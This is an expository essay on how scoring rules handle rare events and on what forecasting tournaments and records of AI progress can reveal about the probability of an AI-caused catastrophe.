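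For a first-of-its-kind event, recent history gives a forecast of zero, and there may be no similar events to learn from. Storm forecasters can learn from strong storms in another ocean, and conflict forecasters may be able to learn from coups in neighbouring countries. Before AI solved its first Millennium Problem, the nearest examples were its solutions to less famous problems, and forecasters had to judge how closely those resembled the harder ones. Sun and colleagues could measure that kind of resemblance by retraining a model and testing it on 20 real storms, but a first event provides only one test, which comes too late to help with the forecast.

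## Can a score weight rare events without rewarding false alarms?

A forecaster who ignores a 2% risk of war loses almost nothing on the Brier score, so an obvious repair is to make wars count for more. Suppose a benchmark's organisers multiply the squared error by a weight *w* when the event happens and leave it alone when it doesn't. For an event with true probability *q*, a forecaster who states *f* then has an expected score of

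*wq*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*².

The forecast with the best expected score is no longer *q* but

*f* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*).

If the war has a 1% chance and the weight is 50, the forecast with the best expected score is 0.5/1.49, or about 34%. Its expected score is 0.33, compared with 0.49 for an honest forecast of 1% (lower is better). The weight makes the best forecast 50 times the true odds of war. The logarithmic score with the same weight also makes 34% the best forecast, so switching to it doesn't help.

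### Judging forecasters only on disasters

As the weight grows, the best forecast approaches 100%. The same incentive arises when people judge forecasters only on the disasters that occurred, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public, though the supreme court later acquitted the scientists. A seismologist who had put the risk at 0.1% would have looked negligent even if that estimate was exactly right.

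Lerch and colleagues show the problem in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. One forecaster knows the predictable part. Another ignores it and makes the same forecast every time. A third, the "extremist", knows it too but always adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to the forecast. The table shows their average scores, where lower is better.

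| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Same forecast every time | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on the extreme cases even though it is by far the worst overall. This reversal disappears when the noise is small, because the well-informed forecaster then gets the extreme cases right too. The reversal is therefore most likely for events that nobody can predict well, which probably include most wars and coups.

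The problem also appears with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

Choosing cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes can also distort the comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to compare two systems on heavy rain, meaning at least 20 mm in an hour. If the agency counts the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, one system's developers can have it forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the rival's forecast. If it counts only the hours when system A forecast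 at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm. An AI benchmark should therefore choose its tail questions by something that no entrant controls, such as a market price from before the forecasts were due.

### Scores as mixtures of decisions

A better way to weight rare events is to start from the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose an aid agency can move its staff out of a city for $1 million, and would lose $100 million if a war started while they were still there. It should move them if the risk is above 1%. Compared with an agency that knew the future, it loses $1 million more on a false alarm and $99 million more on a missed war.

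For a user who acts when the probability is above some other threshold *c*, a false alarm carries a loss of *c* and a miss carries a loss of 1 − *c*, in suitable units. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how much weight to give users at each threshold.

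Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain that the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of *f* has caused a false alarm for every user with a threshold below *f*. With a weight of 2 on each threshold, their costs add up to

∫₀^*f* 2*c* d*c* = *f*²,

which is the Brier score for a no. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above *f* has missed it, and their costs add up to (1 − *f*)².

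This explains why forecasts of 0.1% and 2% have such similar Brier scores. They lead to different decisions only for users with thresholds between 0.1% and 2%, which is 1.9% of the range. The logarithmic score weights each threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out. The thresholds from 0.1% to 2% therefore get about as much total weight as those from 50% to 95%.

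Accuracy uses a single threshold of 50%, which treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed war. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and few papers reported a proper score. They suggest averaging the losses over the thresholds that users might plausibly have. Doctors have similarly complained that the Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use.

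For the risk of war, that range might be 0.5% to 5%. Organisers clip forecasts to the range, take the Brier score, and subtract a constant that depends only on the outcome. Clipping therefore has the same effect as ignoring users whose thresholds fall outside the range.

Organisers can keep the 50-fold weight by asking for honest probabilities, multiplying the odds by 50 themselves, and then applying the weighted Brier score. An honest 1% becomes 34%, which is the optimal report under the weighted score, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. The resulting score is proper, and about three quarters of its weight falls on thresholds below 2%.

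The table compares these scores for a war with a true probability of 2%. It shows how much a forecaster's expected loss exceeds that of someone who forecasts 2%.

| Score | Forecaster says 0.1% | Forecaster says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2% worse | 33% worse |
| Logarithmic | 42% worse | 52% worse |
| Equal weight on thresholds from 0.5% to 5% | 15% worse | 59% worse |
| 50-fold weight after converting the odds | 84% worse | 47% worse |
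| Threshold of 1% only | 102% worse | no difference |

The last row shows the aid agency's position. If the forecast is 0.1%, the agency leaves its staff in place, at an expected avoidable cost of 0.02 × $99 million, or $1.98 million. If the forecast is 2%, it moves them, and the expected waste is 0.98 × $1 million, or $0.98 million. The 0.1% forecast doubles the agency's expected loss but worsens the Brier score by only 2%.

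If the true risk is 2%, a forecast of 10% leads to the same decision as a forecast of 2%, so a score based on one threshold doesn't penalise the exaggeration. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. It still penalises false alarms about smaller risks. If the true risk is 0.2%, a forecast of 10% leads the agency to spend $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000.

A score that favours low thresholds can still be unsuitable for rare events. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses such a score to penalise AI agents that are overconfident about completing a task. The score's weight peaks at a threshold of 25%, and only 0.4% of the weight is on thresholds below 2%, whereas the Brier score puts 2% of its weight there. For questions about war, the new score would be worse than the Brier score, which it was meant to improve on.

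Organisers who can't agree on weights can publish the average cost at every threshold, in a graph called a Murphy diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot one for four sets of solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The US forecasts had lower costs than the Korean ones at every threshold, so every proper score would rank them higher. But the Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) and a worse average logarithmic score, which was infinite. A reader who knows their threshold can compare the costs there without having to choose between the two scores.

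*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that the penalty at one threshold depends only on whether the forecast is above it. A benchmark could therefore score an AI system that only answered whether the risk of war was above 1%.

### Weights for death tolls and other quantities

For quantities such as deaths in a war, the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed a threshold-weighted version of the CRPS in 2011, which Lerch and colleagues describe. The organisers first choose a weight *w*(*z*) for every death toll *z*. They might use 0 for tolls below 1,000 and 1 from there up. For each *z*, they take the forecast probability *P*(*z*) of more than *z* deaths and compare it with *o*(*z*), which is 1 if the actual toll was above *z* and 0 if it wasn't. The score is

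Σ *w*(*z*)(*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))²,

with the sum running over all values of *z*.

The weights don't depend on how many people actually die, so each term is an ordinary Brier score multiplied by a constant, and an honest forecast is optimal for all of them. Peaceful months count too, so false alarms worsen the score. In the simulation, the extremist was back in last place under this score, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster. The forecaster who never changed their forecast got 0.019, almost as good as the best.

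This weighting emphasises large death tolls but not small probabilities. Suppose a country has a 9% chance of a border clash that kills 100 people and a 1% chance of a war that kills 10,000. A forecaster who gives the clash 10% and the war 0 has an expected CRPS only 0.9% worse than one who reports the true probabilities. Counting only tolls of 1,000 and above raises the difference to 1.0%. The difference stays small because the score at each threshold is still a Brier score, which barely penalises a forecaster for treating a small risk as zero.

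The censored likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011, uses logarithms instead. It treats all outcomes that don't matter as a single outcome. If the toll is 1,000 or less, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to that range. If the toll is higher, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual toll, or to a band containing it.

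The same researchers proposed a conditional likelihood score, which depends only on how a forecaster divides the probability among tolls above 1,000. Suppose two forecasters agree that a war with more than 1,000 deaths would have a 20% chance of killing more than 10,000. One gives such a war a 1% chance of happening, and the other 0.01%. The table shows their losses, with tolls above 10,000 as one band.

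| | Forecaster who says 1% | Forecaster who says 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Censored, 20,000 deaths | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Censored, no large war | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Conditional, 20,000 deaths | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Conditional, no large war | 0 | 0 |

The conditional score gives the two forecasters the same score, although one thinks the war is 100 times as likely as the other does. It is proper but useless for judging warnings about whether a war will start. The censored score penalises the forecaster who dismissed the war and also slightly penalises every false alarm.

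### Does weighting help to find the better forecaster?

Lerch and colleagues doubt that these weighted scores help much, even though they are proper. Their main argument comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is compares the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. The ordinary logarithmic score makes almost exactly this comparison. Ignoring the everyday cases discards evidence about which forecaster understands the world better.

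They tested this by comparing a correct bell-curve forecast with an incorrect one whose tails were too heavy. In an earlier version of this experiment, Diks and colleagues enlarged the sample as the focus moved further into the tail, to keep an average of five extreme observations. Weighted scores seemed to get better at identifying the correct forecast as theksample grew, but with the same larger samples, the unweighted logarithmic score did as well or better at the most extreme thresholds.

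A further simulation shows how weighting can favour status-quo forecasts. Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared a forecast whose tail was much too light with one closer to the truth. As they raised the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score increasingly favoured the light-tailed forecast. Once the threshold is so high that no outcome passes it, each forecaster's score depends only on the probability they gave to an outcome passing it, so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability scores best.

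Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that Lerch and colleagues had tested weighting where it could help little. Weighting is meant to find a forecast that is good in the region that matters, even if it is poor elsewhere. In the simulation with 100 outcomes, the two forecasts differed only in the upper half of the range, so ignoring the rest had no benefit.

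Holzmann and Klar compared a forecast that was wrong only about low outcomes with one equally wrong only about high outcomes. Unweighted scores couldn't separate the two forecasts because their errors were the same size overall. Scores weighted towards high outcomes usually favoured the forecast that was right about those outcomes, although the conditional score stopped working once very few observations passed the threshold. Holzmann and Klar also prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among scores that assess only the chosen region, at least for independent observations and two specified forecasts.

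They found a similar pattern in forecasts of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns. Two models had nearly identical logarithmic scores overall, with a test statistic of −0.39. Values beyond about ±1.96 count as significant. On days with losses of more than 1%, the censored score significantly favoured one model (2.38). On days with gains it favoured the other, though not quite significantly (−1.93). But large losses occurred on 30% of the 1,525 days, which gave the researchers hundreds of cases.

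Both sides are right, but about different comparisons. If one AI system is better at everything, scores on ordinary questions will show it sooner than scores on rare events. But an average over all questions can hide a system's poor record on rare events. That is the main worry about AI benchmarks, so Holzmann and Klar's argument is more relevant. It supports scoring rare events separately, but it doesn't justify trusting that score when hardly any of the events have happened.

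Taggart extends the idea to forecasts of a single number, for which Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious remedy. He splits the squared error into two parts, one for users with decision thresholds below some value and one for users with thresholds above it. Both parts encourage forecasters to report their true average. In his example, systems A and B each make 10,000 forecasts.

| | System A | System B |
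|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part for thresholds below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part for thresholds of 10 and above | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The totals are statistically indistinguishable, but A is much better for users with low thresholds and B for users with high ones. The part for high values also penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. If the dividing line is 20 mm of rain, forecasting 30 mm when 10 mm falls adds 300 to this part, while forecasting 10 mm when 30 mm falls adds 100. The total squared error is 400 in both cases, so the part for low values adds the remaining 100 in the first case and 300 in the second.

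### What no score can settle

Some questions about extremes cannot be answered with any score. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that a forecast can be completely wrong about the far tail of a distribution and still have an expected score as close as you like to the best possible one. The proof constructs such a forecast by mixing a tiny share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. As that share shrinks, the loss in score shrinks towards zero, but the added distribution still determines how likely the forecast makes the most extreme outcomes.

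Suppose an epidemic can't kill more than a million people, and a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million chance that it kills a billion. This raises the expected death toll in the forecast by 1,000. The forecaster's expected logarithmic score gets worse by about 0.000001 nats, which no benchmark could detect.

This result is about how a distribution behaves at its furthest extremes. Given enough yes-or-no questions, a strictly proper score can still separate 1% forecasts from 2% forecasts. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that users often need something less extreme, such as the level that losses will exceed 1% of the time, and scores can assess that.

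Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking the tail of a forecast directly, by testing whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied and whether the outcomes that pass it are as severe as implied. For example, about half of those outcomes should be above the median that their forecasts implied for outcomes past the threshold.

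Allen and colleagues corrected 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 places in central Europe in two ways, using distributions with different tails. The average CRPS of the two versions differed by about 1%, and the version with the slightly better score greatly understated the chance of very heavy rain. The other was far more reliable in the tail, though even it failed a test of severity at 5 and 10 mm. A forecaster who chose by average CRPS would have picked the wrong version for flood warnings.

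Tail calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell one case from another. Someone who gives the same long-run distribution every day can pass both checks, just as someone who always states the base rate can be perfectly calibrated. Tail calibration therefore has to accompany a score rather than replace it.

For yes-or-no questions, only the comparison of frequencies applies, but it is easy to do. Suppose a benchmark has 200 independent tail questions and three of the events happen. That is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Forecasts averaging 10% imply 20 events, which is clearly too many. Average forecasts of 0.5% and 4% imply one and eight events, both within the range, so the result can't distinguish between them. A modest number of questions can therefore reveal overestimates like those AI models made in simulated cities, but can't rank two systems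 that both give low probabilities.

Weighting a score cannot make up for a lack of observed rare events. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that rare events can require large samples even when the score is suitable.

### A scorecard for an AI benchmark

An AI benchmark could report its results on rare events separately, using its existing score. The organisers would fix the set of rare-event questions in advance, for example by including every question whose market price or base rate was 5% or less on a date before the entrants submitted their forecasts. ForecastBench could use the market price it already records ten days before its deadline. The set must not depend on which events happened or on what the entrants forecast.

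Organisers could use the logarithmic score as the main measure, with a published probability floor well below the risks in question, or a score weighted towards particular users' thresholds if they have those users in mind. They would show the scores of constant forecasts alongside it, such as always 0.1% and always the base rate. They would also report false alarms, missed events and the total loss for at least one stated threshold. They should announce the threshold in advance, because someone choosing it afterwards could often pick one that makes their preferred forecaster win.

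In this example, six of 400 tail questions resolve to yes. Three entrants each give the same forecast on every question. A fourth has done some research and gives 5% to 80 questions, four of which resolve to yes, and 0.6% to the other 320, two of which resolve to yes. Costs are for the aid agency that acts when a forecast is above 1%, and are measured relative to perfect foresight.

| | Always 0.1% | Always 1.5% | Always 10% | 5% or 0.6% |
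|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logarithmic loss | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.138 | 0.070 |
| Average Brier score | 0.0150 | 0.0148 | 0.0220 | 0.0145 |
| Number of events expected | 0.4 | 6 | 40 | 5.9 |
| False alarms | 0 | 394 | 394 | 76 |
| Missed events | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cost to the agency | $594 million | $394 million | $394 million | $274 million |

The status-quo forecaster in the first column has a Brier score only 0.0005 worse than that of the forecaster who did the research, but costs the agency more than twice as much. The forecaster who always says 1.5% and the one who always says 10% cost the agency the same, because it acts every time on either forecast. The number of events each expected shows that the one who always says 10% exaggerated the risk.

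The result also depends on the user. If a false alarm did one ninth as much harm as a miss, the agency would act only on forecasts above 10%. It would then ignore both of the researcher's forecasts and do no better than with a forecast of 0.1%.

Even with 400 independent questions, the researcher's lead over the constant 1.5% forecast is only about 1.1 standard errors on the logarithmic score. If the pattern continued, the lead would reach two standard errors after about 1,200 questions.

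## What can forecasting records tell us about the risk of an AI catastrophe?

If a forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and humanity survives, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.04. Someone who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to calculate either score. A forecast of 0% will therefore have the best score in any record that people can read, whatever the true risk was.

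Changing the scoring rule doesn't help, because any proper score gives a forecast of 0 the best possible score if the event doesn't happen. In the earlier example with 50 questions about a 2% risk of war, the forecaster who always said 0 came out ahead in 36% of rounds. With extinction, that forecaster comes out ahead in every round that anyone is alive to score. Survivors also always find a historical base rate of zero, however large the risk was.

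Smaller catastrophes leave people to do the scoring. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *q*, and if it happens there is a chance *s* that anyone still scores the forecasts. Among the cases that people score, the catastrophe happens with probability

*sq*/(*sq* + 1 − *q*),

so this is the forecast with the best expected score. If the true risk is 12%, the best forecast is 10.9% when *s* is 90%, 6.4% when *s* is 50%, and 0 when *s* is 0. The effect is the reverse of multiplying the penalty for missed wars by 50. Organisers who knew *s* could correct for it by dividing the penalty for a missed catastrophe by *s*, except when *s* is 0.

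If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could probably still look up old forecasts, so this distortion should be modest. The bigger difficulty is that we can score forecasts against only one history. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) note in *False Dichotomy Alert* that nobody will ever know how lucky we have been to avoid a third world war so far.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

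The largest tournament on these risks ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. (A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written arguments with teammates, and could win prizes for persuading others. They made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

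The table gives the median estimates. A catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means that AI reduces the human population to below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
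| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Years without an AI catastrophe will do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. Someone who thinks the two groups' catastrophe estimates are equally likely to be correct should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.1% if 2030 passes without a catastrophe, and to 52.7% if 2100 does. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, and would raise their confidence in the experts to 85%.

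The smallest numbers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. In a comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and for experts, who mostly had settled views. Nobody has measured how much less it matters for these groups. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities.

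The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite prizes for good arguments.

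### How accurate were the participants?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI benchmarks and competitions, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
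|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four questions were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a probability of about one in 32,000 for all four results together, and the experts' about one in 500. The evidence would then favour the experts by a factor of 65. But the same improvement in language models caused all four results. If a single cause fully determined them, the probability of all four could be as high as 2.3% on the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% on the experts', which would favour the experts by a factor of less than four.

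The same people expected too much change in climate technology, and the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what the experts had. So the participants did not generally predict that nothing would change.

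Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups didn't beat either an algorithm that always predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change algorithm, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

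The institute had hoped to learn whether the most accurate forecasters were more worried about long-run risks or less. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With about 169 people, a correlation of around 0.15 or more would usually have been distinguishable from chance. The institute could have missed a weaker correlation, or even a stronger one if 38 questions, many of them related, were too few to measure accuracy well. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

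Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. A participant who leaned towards "no" on every question would have scored well on the unlikely events that didn't happen, and would also have given a low probability of extinction. Their accuracy on those events would then be no reason to trust their extinction estimate.

### Forecasts of AI progress since then

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. It solved a Millennium Problem in 2026, though top forecasters had given that only a 5% chance. AI researchers were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

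Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on a forecasting panel, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
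| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The forecasters expected AI to improve, and they did better than someone who assumed that every score would stay where it was, so status-quo bias is a poor description of most of these errors. Todd attributes them to weak extrapolation. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. The same amount of progress that raises a benchmark score from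 2% to 4% would raise it from 10% to about 20%, not 12%. AI models made a similar mistake in the simulated worlds described earlier, where they expected growth but too little of it.

Bad luck could account for some of this, because all four rows depend on whether the faster pace continued and so may amount to one surprise instead of four. But luck becomes a worse explanation the longer the errors continue, and Alexander says forecasters have been too slow every year. If errors were equally likely in either direction and independent from year to year, forecasts would be too slow four years in a row about 6% of the time. Some experts told Alexander that they don't think there is a problem.

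The 5% forecast is harder to classify, because one question can't show whether the forecasters relied too much on the lack of a precedent or misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

Predictions of little change did hold up for the wider economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An AI catastrophe would affect the world outside the laboratory, so these forecasts may be at least as relevant to it as forecasts of benchmark scores.

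### From fast progress to catastrophe

A forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would become powerful could still be right about what happens afterwards. In the tournament's follow-up survey, participants were asked to assume that AI would be able to replace human labour entirely by 2070, so their views on the consequences can be separated from their views on timing.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
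|---|---|---|
| AI extinction risk, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction risk, assuming such AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If the superforecasters had been certain that such AI was coming, their median estimate would have risen by a factor of about four. It would still have been half of what the experts said without that assumption. The ratio between the groups falls only from about nine to six, so most of their disagreement is about how dangerous powerful AI would be. (The wording differed slightly between the two rows, and only 21 to 23 experts answered.)

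A later Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI supports the same conclusion. The concerned group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. Yet Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups saw around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar estimates, 40% and 30%, for a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years. The sceptics mostly expected the harm to come later.

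Faster progress is still a reason to raise a low estimate. It makes powerful AI more likely by any given date and leaves less time to develop safety methods and regulation. Some participants in the tournament made this argument, and others replied that AI would also help with safety research. A superforecaster who accepts that AI is arriving sooner than expected should probably give an estimate above 0.38%, but we can't tell from the record of missed benchmarks how much higher.

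### Can a good record on ordinary events carry over?

The case for low estimates begins with the many predictions of disaster that turned out to be wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't. Such failures are evidence about the risk of famine, since many people would have survived to record one. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because anyone still alive to check a prediction of extinction will find that it failed.

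The superforecasters also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that specialists tend to raise false alarms about events that fit their theories. A catastrophe that requires several unlikely steps should get a low probability, even from someone who expects AI to improve quickly.

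The opposing view is that skill at forecasting common events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. Tetlock and his colleagues, who developed the superforecasting programme, concede much of this. The organisers of the tournaments in which superforecasters became known chose questions that they thought had a 10–90% chance of resolving to yes. Tetlock and his colleagues expect the benefits of their selection and training methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be before those benefits are too small to be worthwhile.

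Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, also objects that even a perfect probability can leave out most of the danger. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no bets from real exposures, where the loss depends on how bad the event is. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) complains that researchers too often substitute one for the other.

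Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the mathematics. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that a war kills more than *x* people, the expected number of deaths from outcomes above a threshold *K* is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫_*K*^∞ *P*(*x*) d*x*.

If there is a 1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, the first term is 10 deaths. The second depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises, which we can't infer from the 1% forecast.

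| Each doubling of the death toll cuts its probability by | Second term |
|---|---|
| 75% | 10 deaths |
| 52% | about 170 deaths |
| 29%, with a maximum of 8 billion deaths | about 61,000 deaths |

A forecaster who correctly said 1% would get the same score in all three cases. Taleb and colleagues think wars and pandemics resemble the last row, where the expected toll would be infinite if the world's population didn't limit it.

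Tetlock and colleagues reply that the two approaches serve different purposes. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of all events, superforecasters raise false alarms on 16% of the occasions when nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Policymakers then decide how many false alarms they will tolerate, and for a possible catastrophe they might tolerate many. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on probabilities, stated or not, because without some estimate of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

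Tetlock and colleagues say that the two sides' joint paper recognised the approaches as complementary, but Taleb and colleagues say it meant the opposite.

Taleb's argument applies well to AI disasters of unknown size. Even if we can forecast well whether an AI accident will kill more than 100 people, we still don't know whether it might kill a million. But the loss from extinction can't get any larger, so its probability is most of what we need to know, and nobody has shown they can estimate it. Tetlock and colleagues are right that governments have to set priorities somehow, which is a reason to want better estimates but not to trust the ones superforecasters have already given.

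### Scoring forecasters on each other's forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the tournament's organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what other participants would say, and those who came closest got the best scores. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that if you expect another group of skilled forecasters to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the truth yourself.

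They tested this with 1,284 members of the public, who answered ten questions about things like Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group could win money for forecasts close to the outcomes, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by random draw. The table shows median errors in standardised units, where lower is better.

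| Reward for | Main measure | Measure using the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure and slightly but significantly worse on the other. However, superforecasters have a good record on questions like these, so a participant who tried to match their forecasts was also aiming near the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters' forecasts about AI in 2100 are also near the truth.

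The method can also reward status-quo forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who share a prize if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. A careful analysis would produce 500 million, but all three also win if they all say 0. The researchers prove that the forecasters will give the careful answer if at least one of them always does the analysis, the others know this, and everyone who does the analysis expects to reach the same conclusion. The superforecasters and experts still disagreed about AI after four months, so the last condition seems doubtful here.

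In the tournament, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. High scorers may have had better judgment, but their scores may also reflect familiarity with a small community whose estimates happen to be low. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they better predicted other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and talked to for years. The two groups predicted the experts equally well.

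Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recognise that agreement between teams may come from shared mistakes. They recommend trusting reciprocal scores only where the scores help predict things researchers can check.

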